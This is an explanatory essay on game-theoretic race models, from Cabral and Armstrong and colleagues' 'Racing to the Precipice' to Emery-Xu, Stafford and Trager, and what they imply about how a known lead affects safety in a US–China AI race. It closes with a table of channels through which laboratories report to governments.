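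A leader can also protect itself by copying. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), two laboratories with fixed budgets each choose between two lines of research, such as two ceramics that might make a better superconductor. If they choose the same line, both succeed or both fail, and the gap stays the same. The leader therefore wants to match the laggard's choice, while the laggard wants to choose differently. When one line is slightly more promising, the leader chooses it more often than the laggard does, so the gap tends to grow. When one line is much more promising, both choose it.

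Cabral compares this to a sailing race between two boats, in which the leader copies the other boat's moves. He warns that the best strategy is much less clear with more boats. That warning applies to AI, where each country has several strong laboratories. He also supposes that a leader who could watch the laggard choose first would pull further ahead. That would give a leading state a reason to spy on its rival's research methods as well as its progress.

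In these models, a leader that plays safe chooses steady, predictable progress over a gamble. This is not the same as testing a system for dangerous behaviour. A laggard's failed gamble harms only the laggard there, but if the gamble is to skip safety tests on a powerful technology, it may also harm the leader and everyone else. Economists and AI researchers began to model that danger in 2013.

### States that cannot leave the race

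The political scientist Vally Koubi's 1999 model of military technology races has states as its competitors, because a state that loses still has to live with the winner, whereas a firm that drops out of a patent race loses only what it has spent.

The step race can show part of the difference. Suppose the loser is penalized 80 as well as missing the prize of 100. Winning is then 180 better than losing, and both states behave as if they were racing for a prize of 180. When the leader has two steps to go and its rival has three, the leader sprints 71 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. States that are level also sprint with up to eight steps to go instead of four. So a leader that fears losing eases off much less when its lead is small.

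With a larger reward, the follower quits slightly more often, about 90 percent of the time instead of 85. Fudenberg and colleagues claim that a larger reward increases the follower's effort as well as the leader's, but according to their equation, the follower's effort falls in this position. When more is at stake, a smaller chance that the follower will sprint is enough to keep the leader on guard.

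If the lead is two steps, raising the stakes doesn't change what either side does. The laggard still stops, because no amount of effort would win, and the leader still slows down. This winner-take-all model fits the Cold War badly. The Soviets pursued both the atomic bomb and multiple-warhead missiles after the Americans had them, because their own arsenal could still deter the United States. A leading government therefore can't count on a laggard to give up if it would still gain from finishing second.

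Although it was ahead, the United States did not ease off either. In late 1961 its lead in deployed missiles was many steps long. But McNamara was ordering missiles for the mid-1960s, so the lead that mattered depended on how far the Soviets could get before those missiles were deployed. By that measure the lead was short, and the models predict that a leader with a short lead will keep spending heavily.

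## 2013: a race model in which safety rises with a known lead

The economists' models show when a leader has room to slow down, but they leave out the harm a hasty winner could do to others. Armstrong and colleagues added that danger in a report that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published in October 2013. They wrote about teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but the same mathematics applies to states and to other technologies that strongly favour whoever finishes first.

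In the model from "Racing to the Precipice", the leading team is more careful when it has a longer known lead. But a tiny lead is almost as dangerous as no lead, and the average risk of disaster can rise when teams learn each other's strength.

### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams draws a capability, *c*, at random between 0 and *μ* (mu), with every value equally likely. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe capability as how quickly a team could develop the technology without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.

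Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. As in the small two-state example, a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus enmity (*e*), and a disaster is worth 0.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and takes every precaution, which is a safety level of 1, so it scores 0.5. Team B has a capability of 0.9 but sets its safety at 0.3, so it scores 0.6 and wins. Because the winner's safety level is 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

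Because the model subtracts safety from a laboratory's score, a lead of 1 is just enough to allow full safety against a rival that takes no precautions. If removing all danger would delay a laboratory by twelve months, a six-month lead would count as 0.5. Nobody knows the real delay for AI, but officials who learn the size of their lead also need to know how long adequate safety work would take.

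The parameter *μ* sets how much talent and resources matter compared with corner-cutting. When *μ* is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of its safety, but when *μ* is 10, cutting corners rarely changes who wins. Risk falls as *μ* rises in all three information cases, and when *μ* is close to 0 the teams take almost no precautions.

### How much safety each team chooses

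The Nash equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues found the following safety levels, with a maximum of 1 in each case:

- No information: every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*).
- Private information: a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- Public information: the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ (delta) is the gap between its capability and the next team's.

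To derive the results for no information and private information, suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. The cut makes the team more likely to win but makes its victory more dangerous. In equilibrium, these two effects on the team's expected payoff cancel out.

With no information, all teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*μ*. A win is worth *s*, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning instead of losing gains the team *es*, and the expected gain from the cut is ε*es*/*μ*. The expected loss is ε/*n*, because the extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

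Armstrong and colleagues thought the case in which teams do not know their own capability was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed. It describes today's laboratories less well, because they measure each new model.

With private information, a more capable team has a higher score, so one of two teams with capability *x* wins with probability *x*/*μ*. Suppose each team's safety is a fixed fraction, *k*, of its capability. An extra unit of capability then adds only 1 − *k* to the score, so cutting safety by ε raises the score as much as ε/(1 − *k*) more capability would, and raises the chance of winning by ε/((1 − *k*)*μ*). Multiplying this by *es*, which is now *ekx*, and setting the result equal to the expected loss of ε*x*/*μ* gives *ek* = 1 − *k*, or *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). The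 formula for *n* teams follows in the same way.

When enmity is 1, this is the same problem as bidding in a sealed-bid auction. A bidder offers less than the item is worth to it and keeps the difference if it wins. Against one rival, the best offer is half the item's value. A team likewise uses half its capability to compete and keeps the other half as safety.

With public information, the laggard can overtake only by setting its safety just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, the probability that its technology works. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake if (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that gives the laggard no reason to cut its own safety and overtake.

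In this case, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the laggard chooses a safety level of (1 − *e*) times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. This keeps the laggard close enough to win if the leader lowers its safety further. When enmity is 1, the laggard takes no precautions. That does no damage here, because the leader is certain to win and only the winner's technology can cause a disaster.

### What a known lead buys

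The table shows the leader's safety level when both teams know the gap.

| Gap | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When enmity is 1, a leader with a gap of 0.1 wins the race but has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster. With a gap of 0.5 the chance falls to 50 percent, and with a gap of 1 it falls to zero. Confirming a lead therefore helps safety if the lead is large. If officials and their rival both learn that the lead is very small, the model predicts a race with hardly any precautions.

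Evenly matched teams choose zero safety at any enmity above 0. In the small example with two states, careful states with an enmity of 0.1 had no reason to start reducing safety, because they could only choose between full safety and a 15 percent risk. The teams in this model can instead give up safety in tiny amounts. The smallest cut turns an even chance into a certain win and adds almost no risk. The rival responds with its own small cut, and this continues until neither has any safety left. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* defends the two-way choice as closer to how governments decide. Small cuts probably describe laboratories better, since a laboratory can always shorten a test by another week.

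The *e* in Δ/*e* is the laggard's enmity, because the formula comes from the laggard's decision whether to overtake. How much the leader dislikes losing has no effect. A leader can therefore be safer with the same lead if it makes defeat less frightening to its rival. If the laggard's enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, a gap of 0.5 allows full safety instead of half. Pressing the advantage, for example by extracting concessions, could give the laggard more to fear from losing, so that the same lead allows less safety.

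Bova and colleagues modelled competing firms that promise in advance to give away part of the winner's profits. Suppose enmity is 1, each firm pledges half the prize, and the firms consider such a donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity is then (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.625, and a gap of 0.5 now gives a safety level of 0.8. The scheme's weakness, which Bova and colleagues accept, is that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. It would be even harder to hold a state to such a pledge.

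### Why knowing more can be more dangerous

The formulas give the safety level for a particular gap. To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all the capabilities that chance might give the teams. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the results are:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk of disaster | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
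| Chance that the winner is fully safe | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Chance that the risk exceeds 50% | 0% | 25% | 44% |
| Chance that the risk exceeds 90% | 0% | 1% | 10% |

In this model, teams may take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this the "curse of too much information". It is an example of an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true knowledge. If neither team knows how capable it or its rival is, each sees an even chance of winning and can improve it only slightly by cutting corners, so both stay fully safe. With private information, where each team knows only its own capability, a team that knows it is weak takes risks. With public information, where both capabilities are known, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close.

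Public information gives full safety in the quarter of cases where the gap is 1 or more, but it still has the highest average risk. Gaps larger than 1 add no further safety, so wide leads in some races don't offset narrow leads in others. As a result, the average safety level is only 7/12, although the average gap is 2/3.

Individual races can differ from the average. Suppose enmity is 1, *μ* is 2 and the leader's capability is 1.6. With private information, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 whatever its rival's capability. If both sides then learn that the rival's capability is 0.6, the leader raises its safety to 1, but if they learn that it is 1.4, the leader lowers its safety to 0.2. At these values of enmity and *μ*, publishing both capabilities makes the outcome safer exactly when the laggard has less than half the leader's capability, which happens half the time. The average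 is relevant to a government deciding whether to create a disclosure system before it knows who is ahead, but not to one that has already confirmed a large lead.

The advantage of private information over public information grows when capability matters more. If *μ* is 10 and enmity is still 1, the risk is about 1 percent with private information and 10 percent with public information. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as *μ* rises. The winner can be dangerous under public information whenever the top two teams are close in capability, whether they are strong or weak.

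When enmity is low, the ranking can reverse. The table gives the average risk for two teams.

| Enmity | *μ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 19% |

When enmity (*e*) and the maximum capability (*μ*) are both 0.5, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only one-third (0.5/1.5) if it doesn't know its rival's capability. If capabilities are public, the average safety level is one-third, and a leader with the largest possible gap is fully safe. Under private information, a team with a capability below 1 never chooses full safety, however low the enmity, because a rival might be just behind. Under public information, a small lead is enough for full safety when enmity is low. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer until *μ* reaches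 about 1.67, and private information is safer above that.

Armstrong and colleagues would therefore encourage teams to share information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. If the United States and China each regard the other's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, the model gives a reason not to disclose a narrow lead.

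Telling a rival how capable you are is different from giving it your research. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, warned that openness about source code and science, and possibly about capability, could make the race so close that a team using any safety method that caused delay could not win. In the 2013 model, a leader that shares all its research reduces the gap to 0, and safety also falls to 0.

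*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reaches the opposite conclusion about sharing research. In its illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses top human experts. They would take 69 months under a common rule on research, or if they all published their capability findings immediately. Sharing slows them because they compete only through the speed of their research, and nobody can get ahead if everyone shares every result. In the 2013 model, teams with equal capabilities can still get ahead by cutting safety. Real laboratories can compete in both ways, so sharing would probably reduce the pressure to speed up research but not the pressure to cut safety.

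Adding teams usually raises the risk. With enmity at 1 and *μ* at 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 percent with no information, from 33 to 67 percent with private information and from 42 to 67 percent with public information. In the public case, the risk rises because the average gap between the top two teams halves, from 2/3 to 1/3. When information is private and capability matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk slightly. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 4, it falls from 4.7 to 4.0 percent because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

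### Why this leader never presses its advantage

The model gives the leader no way to press its advantage. The leader's capability is fixed during the race, and it chooses only its level of safety. It cannot invest more in research, deny its rival computer chips or sabotage its rival's work. It can use a spare lead only to take more precautions, so the model predicts restraint partly because it leaves out the alternatives.

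The model also has a single prize, worth the same whatever the winning margin, which rules out any wish to press the advantage. Suppose instead that a safe victory is worth 1 plus twice the winning margin in score, that enmity is 1 and that the laggard takes no precautions. With a gap of 1, a fully safe leader wins by a margin of zero and has an expected payoff of 1. If it lowers its safety to 0.75, it wins by 0.25 and its expected payoff rises to 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, so it accepts a one-in-four risk of disaster. It returns to full safety only when the gap reaches 1.5. In this example, wanting a wider margin does not remove the incentive for restraint, but the leader needs a larger lead before it is fully careful.

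The model also assigns no value to being ahead before the finish. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that technology companies already gain from having the best AI so far. Another agreed that the objection holds for any path to superintelligence that includes a long period with useful intermediate systems. That describes AI in 2026 well, since laboratories earn billions from models that nobody considers the end of the race. The model ends when somebody wins, but a loser might keep building its own system, with its own risk of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes the same simplification and lists it as a limitation.

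The teams also choose their level of safety only once. A leader therefore cannot race now to build a longer lead and use it to work on safety later, which is the strategy American officials describe when they say that being first will help them manage the risks. A commenter in *AI arms race* pointed out that a laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe that their next system could threaten humanity. This weakens the claim that learning about one's own progress adds danger, because that knowledge might also prompt caution. Armstrong and colleagues suggested replacing the single choice with a process over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does this by letting two firms choose their speed at every date.

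The model also has no government overseeing the laboratories, although a commenter in *AI arms race* proposed adding a regulator. This matters for a national lead because Δ is the gap between the two best teams, whatever their nationality. If an American laboratory is 0.1 ahead of another American laboratory and 0.5 ahead of the best Chinese one, its safety level at an enmity of 1 is 0.1. If the US government could make the American laboratories act as one team, the level would rise to 0.5. Governments also have domestic rivals, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that a party trying to keep the American presidency may favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interest.

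In the model, the only reason to skip precautions is that somebody else might win. This makes it a useful benchmark, because if a leader with a large, confirmed lead hurries anyway, fear of losing can't be the explanation. The Manhattan Project, for example, kept its pace after Germany had dropped out of the race, partly because of the war with Japan.

Other assumptions affect how much a lead increases safety but do not rule out pressing the advantage. One is that the highest score always wins, so even the smallest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of a race with luck. In their model, public information can become safer than private information when luck matters more, even if enmity is high.

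The model also assumes that the teams differ only in capability. They feel the same enmity, have the same information and suffer equally from a disaster. The model therefore doesn't cover the case where the officials know both capabilities and Beijing is unaware of this, or where one state fears disaster more than its rival does. Enmity is capped at 1, so no team considers a rival's victory worse than a disaster, though Armstrong and colleagues accept that such hatred is possible. Stafford and colleagues give the leader and the laggard different positions and find that a very hostile laggard close behind may cut corners. The 2013 model misses this danger because its leader is certain to win.

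Finally, the model assumes that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. In *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that safety and performance always conflict. Customers may reward careful companies, and an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. He thought the simple race model was useful mainly for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models. If some safety work doesn't slow development, a leader can do that work whatever the size of its lead, and can do the rest with a shorter lead than the model implies.

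## 2021 to 2024: race models with luck, learning and a reckless laggard

In the 2013 model, once both sides know the gap, the laggard never wins, so its recklessness does no harm. The political scientist Robert Trager and co-authors dropped that assumption in three papers. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a laggard sometimes wins. Stafford and colleagues let two states decide repeatedly whether to deploy a technology they don't yet fully understand. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leader could keep a laggard out of the race by sharing technology with it. The first paper was peer reviewed and published in 2023. The other two are 2022 drafts marked preliminary.

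### How luck changes a known lead

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the 2013 rules, and a state's performance, *k*, is still its capability minus its safety level. But the better performer no longer wins for certain. State 1's chance of winning is

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is decisiveness. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A state whose performance is 0.1 better wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 2, 65 percent when it is 6 and 99 percent when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, both states' safety levels approach those of the 2013 model.

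Luck makes the biggest difference when the rivals are level. If two equal states choose the same safety, *s*, and one gives up a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε*m*/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the expected gain is ε*mes*/4. The expected loss is ε/2, because the extra danger matters only in the half of cases where the state wins. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = 2/(*me*), with a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, two level states are fully safe when *m* is 2, but their safety falls to 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 0.11 when it is 20.

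The same method works for unequal states. The table shows the chance of disaster when both states know the gap and enmity is 0.9.

| Gap in capability | *m* = 2 | *m* = 6 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 46% | 44% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 0% |

Luck makes a race between level rivals safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win, but it makes a long lead less safe. With a gap of 1 and *m* at 6, the leader takes every precaution, but the laggard sets its safety at about 0.3 and still wins 15 percent of the time. When *m* is 2, an uneven race is slightly more dangerous than a level one, because only the laggard has a reason to cut corners. A race can therefore be unsafe even when a confirmed lead makes the leader fully careful.

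As in the 2013 model, revealing capabilities makes distant rivals more careful and close rivals more reckless. Which effect is larger on average depends on *m*. In a case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where *μ* is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

The reason is that evenly matched rivals quickly become safer when luck matters more, as the formula 2/(*me*) shows. With private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that cut corners on safety because they expect to be behind. A slightly larger role for luck hardly changes that expectation, so their safety rises slowly. A race in which no state knows even its own capability is never more dangerous than one with private information.

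The value of 6 applies only to this case, so a government couldn't use it as a general threshold even if it could measure *m*. Without luck, the 2013 formulas give an average risk of about 49 percent at these settings, whether information is private or public. With lower enmity, public information would be safer even without luck.

Nobody has measured *m* for a real technology, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confident researchers are. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, which implies low decisiveness. By 1942 they could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and the Manhattan Project's cost grew to 0.4 percent of American output by 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues connect the spending to this new confidence, but the United States' entry into the war in December 1941 would also explain much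 of the increase.

In 2023 they warned against hype about language models and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That warning is harder to rely on in 2026. They expect *m* to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and the leading laboratories are now improving a kind of system they already know how to build. If AI has become a decisive race, publicising a narrow lead is more dangerous than their advice on disclosure suggests.

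### When the loser's safety also counts

In the basic model, overall safety depends only on the winner's safety. In practice, both sides may run dangerous tests before anybody wins, and a disaster in either country could harm the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as *γ* (gamma) times the winner's safety plus (1 − *γ*) times the loser's, with *γ* between 0.5 and 1. In every information case, the race becomes more dangerous as the weight on the loser's safety grows.

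There are two causes. Each state now controls only part of the overall safety, so it has less reason to take precautions. The loser, which tends to be the weaker and less careful state, now also affects the outcome. When no state knows its own capability, each state's safety is multiplied by *γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *e*), unless it was already at the maximum. With enmity (*e*) at 0.9 and equal shares for winner and loser (*γ* = 0.5), the factor is 0.55, so each state takes just over half the precautions it otherwise would.

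This weakens the case for relying on a lead to make AI safe. An American laboratory that spends six months on testing reduces the danger from its own system, but not the danger from a similar system that a Chinese laboratory tests in a hurry.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they fear a disaster. A state chooses less safety when its rival fears a disaster less, because it must keep up with the rival's corner-cutting. They suggest that democracies fear disasters more than autocracies do. They base this on research into military casualties, which may not apply to accidents with a new technology.

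### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical races, sorted by what the states knew and how far apart they were. They then describe the risk the laggard took.

| Information | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | South African bomb: low risk | Missile race: high risk |
| Public | Space race: high risk | Non-proliferation treaty: low risk |

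The missile race is the least convincing example. The explanation given for the American build-up, that Washington believed the Soviets were far ahead, fits the late 1950s. But most of the building came after Washington had learned that it was well ahead, and the model predicts less competition in that situation.

Another problem with the case is that Emery-Xu and colleagues intend their model for races to a new technology, but by 1961 both countries had working missiles and were deciding how many to build. The Americans' belief was also mistaken, whereas states in the model are uncertain but correct about the odds.

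The space race fits better, because the United States hurried after Sputnik. South Africa is an odd example of a small gap, since the superpowers had been decades ahead of it.

Most states that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons did stay out of a race they could see they were losing. Stafford and Trager also attribute this to the civilian nuclear technology the treaty offered them in return. With only one case in each cell, the table can't separate the effect of information from such causes. It also covers only laggards' behavior, so it offers no evidence on whether leaders become more careful when they know they are ahead.

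### When a laggard gambles

Stafford and colleagues replace the single choice of safety with a repeated one. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. Each period, it also sees both levels and decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. A state that deploys can use its most powerful version or an older, weaker one that it understands better. Each deployment ends in victory, in a disaster that harms both states, or in neither, in which case the race continues. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

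When the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, the leader can deploy the level 1 version fairly safely because it has learned more since developing that version. The same version is dangerous for the laggard to deploy because it is the newest the laggard has.

Suppose enmity is 0.7 and attempts have these results:

- The laggard's only version wins 20 percent of the time and causes a disaster 30 percent of the time.
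- The leader's older version wins 48 percent of the time and causes a disaster 2 percent of the time.
- The leader's newest version wins 50 percent of the time and causes a disaster 30 percent of the time.

The state that deploys the more powerful version goes first, and a coin toss breaks ties. Another assumption is that learning is so slow that attempts usually settle the race before either state moves up a level. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier models, so a rival's safe win is worth 0.3.

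| What the states do | Leader wins | Laggard wins | Disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader uses older version, laggard waits | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Leader uses older version, laggard deploys | 48% | 20% | 32% | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Leader uses newest version, laggard deploys | 56% | 4% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Both wait until one moves up a level | 74% | 24% | 2% | 0.81 | 0.46 |
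| States are level at 2, both use older version | 48% | 48% | 4% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

If the laggard waits while the leader deploys, it almost certainly loses. Deploying makes a disaster far more likely, but at this level of enmity a disaster is only a little worse than defeat for the laggard, so it deploys too. Although the leader began with a comfortable lead and a cautious plan, it then switches to its newest and most dangerous version, which it understands less well. The laggard's chance of winning drops from 20 to 4 percent, and the risk of disaster rises from 32 to 40 percent.

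In this example, the leader hurries mainly to stop the laggard from winning. Stafford and colleagues also stress a second motive, ending the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard will gamble anyway, the leader faces a 60 percent chance of disaster if it waits and a 32 percent chance if it deploys its older version. The second motive disappears when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

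Both states would do better if both waited, with the leader getting 0.81 instead of 0.57 and the laggard 0.46 instead of 0.21. But if the laggard waits, the leader can get 0.96 by deploying its older version. The laggard knows this, and the leader can't promise to hold back.

Stafford and colleagues rule out such promises by considering only strategies that depend on current knowledge levels, not on what each side did earlier. If the states could respond to past behavior, the threat of a return to racing would be enough to sustain the truce in this example. A leader that broke the truce would expect a payoff of about 0.76, less than the 0.81 from keeping it. The model makes patience look easy, though, because neither state minds how long the race takes.

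Whether any of this applies depends on how hostile the laggard is. In the example, a laggard with enmity below about 0.58 waits even if the leader deploys its older version. Between 0.58 and about 0.78, it gambles only if the leader deploys. Above that, it gambles even if the leader waits, so restraint by the leader alone achieves nothing.

### Why a close race can be safer

In the last row of the table, the laggard catches up and the risk of disaster falls from 40 to 4 percent, because the former laggard can now use the same weapon more safely and has a good chance of winning without a gamble. This is the most surprising result, since in the 2013 model a level race with public information is the most dangerous kind.

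In Stafford and colleagues' model, the relative danger of uneven and level races depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the older version settles the race, through victory or disaster. If this product is above a certain threshold, an uneven race is more dangerous. Below the threshold, the laggard waits and a level race is more dangerous. But if the product is no more than twice the older version's risk of disaster, nobody deploys until somebody has mastered the technology, and the risk is zero. They prove this for cases where the older version is safe enough, the newest version is moderately risky and learning is either very slow or very fast. Their numerical calculations give similar results for a wide range of other values.

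A laggard whose technology has almost no chance of working gives up, and the race is then often at its safest. The danger therefore comes from a hostile laggard that could still win. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba partly fits this pattern, though he had other reasons for it.

A government that presses its advantage could therefore make the race more dangerous. Export controls that push China far enough back might make it give up, but controls that leave it behind and still capable could give it good reason to gamble. Stafford and colleagues mention that other countries might make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader move further ahead. They caution against treating this as general advice and would rather reduce enmity.

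Spending on safety can also make a disaster more likely. Stafford and colleagues plot how two states behave at an enmity of 0.3 as the newest version's risk of disaster varies. When the risk is above about 20 percent, neither state deploys while one is behind. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the leader begins to deploy its older version. Below about 17 percent, both states always deploy their newest version. Safety research that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the chance of a disaster, because both states would start using technology they had been avoiding. If enmity is high, states may already be using their newest versions, and making those versions safer then reduces the risk.

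The main weakness is that states in this model can't change how fast they learn, so a leader can't use its lead to speed up research and a laggard can't work harder to catch up. The model's results also describe the least dangerous of several possible equilibria, so real states that fail to coordinate could face more danger.

### Sharing technology to keep the laggard out

Stafford and Trager allow for the promises that the deployment model excludes. In each period, two states choose whether to pay for AI research. Research brings immediately useful discoveries and sometimes failures that harm both states. One discovery will be a transformative AI that gives a lasting advantage to the state that finds it first, but nobody knows which discovery it will be.

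Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant. The leader never shares the final discovery. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends and both race. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without doing the research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer failures, because only one state is experimenting.

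In one worked case, each state has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period it does research, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the transformative one. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. The bargain holds only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. With a lead of three or more, the leader prefers to race because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this need for a middling gap the Goldilocks effect.

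When the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1 in this case, the two sides reach no bargain, whatever the gap between them. The laggard would accept a deal, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to offer one. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier, whereas enmity has the opposite effect in the other two models. The leader offers restraint here because it fears losing, so an assessment that confirms a large lead removes its reason to bargain.

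If AI's everyday benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If they are larger, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, because those benefits alone justify the research. A leader that greatly fears the laggard's accidents will then share with it whenever the gap is large. AI already earns large revenues in 2026, so a Chinese government that gave up the race to transformative AI would probably still want its companies to develop ordinary products.

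Sharing technology can sometimes keep a laggard out of the race when paying it would fail. If the laggard accepted payments and did no research, the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader stopped paying. A laggard that foresees this races from the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

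Stafford and Trager also test what happens when one side can't monitor the other. In one version, the laggard can do secret research that only an accident will reveal. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares on a fixed schedule. In both versions, the bargain survives in some cases. The second version resembles the position of officials who have read a laboratory's confidential report, because Washington would know how far ahead it was and Beijing would not.

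Stafford and Trager's historical example is the non-proliferation treaty. Under the first American and Soviet drafts, other states would give up nuclear weapons without a guarantee of help in return. States without the bomb objected, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, and nine have them. Researchers disagree about how much the offer of civilian technology helped limit the spread of weapons. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

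The treaty is a weak precedent for the United States and China. Washington and Moscow already had the weapon and were bargaining over it with much weaker countries, many of them allies under their protection. Neither persuaded the other to give up the race.

The proposed bargain also combines restraint with pressing the advantage. The leader gives away useful technology and accepts a limit on its lead. But it keeps researching, does not choose a level of safety, and secures the final prize. The Baruch Plan would similarly have preserved the American lead until its last stage. A laggard with high enmity would have to accept certain defeat in return for the technology.

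### Small, middling and large leads compared

The table gives each model's prediction when both sides know the gap. The first model's entries assume a decisiveness of 6 and an enmity of 0.2 (low) or 0.9 (high). The deployment model has few knowledge levels, so its small gap is a tie, and in its large gap the laggard's technology is too weak to win. In the sharing model, the penalty for losing is 4 under high enmity and 1 under low enmity.

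| Model | Enmity | Small gap | Middling gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Low | Leader fully careful | Leader fully careful | Leader fully careful |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | High | Leader cuts corners heavily | Leader partly careful | Leader fully careful, but a reckless laggard may win by luck |
| Stafford and colleagues | Low | Both wait or use an older version | Leader waits or uses an older version, laggard waits | Leader waits or uses an older version, laggard waits |
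| Stafford and colleagues | High | Both use an older version | Laggard gambles, leader deploys early and may use its newest version | Laggard waits, leader waits or uses an older version |
| Stafford and Trager | Low | Both race, leader won't share | Both race, leader won't share | Both race, leader won't share |
| Stafford and Trager | High | Both race, laggard refuses a deal | Leader shares, laggard stops research | Both race, leader refuses a deal |

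## 2023 to 2026: what confidential laboratory reports tell a government about its lead

In most race models, the best course depends on whether the lead is narrow or wide, so a government needs to know which it has. To find out, it must assess both its own country's laboratories and its rival's. American laboratories now report, or soon will, to about half a dozen public bodies in Washington, the states, London and Brussels. Most of these reports concern accidents or dangerous abilities, and only some reach the officials who could compare them with intelligence on China.

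### Where the reports go

| Channel | What the laboratory provides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| US order of October 2023, repealed January 2025 | Training plans, protection of model weights, safety test results | Commerce Department |
| Voluntary testing agreements | Access to new models, often before release | Testing institutes in Washington and London |
| US order of June 2026 | Early access for tests of hacking ability | National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies |
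| US incident reporting, October 2026 | Security incidents and repairs | White House Super Intelligence Force |
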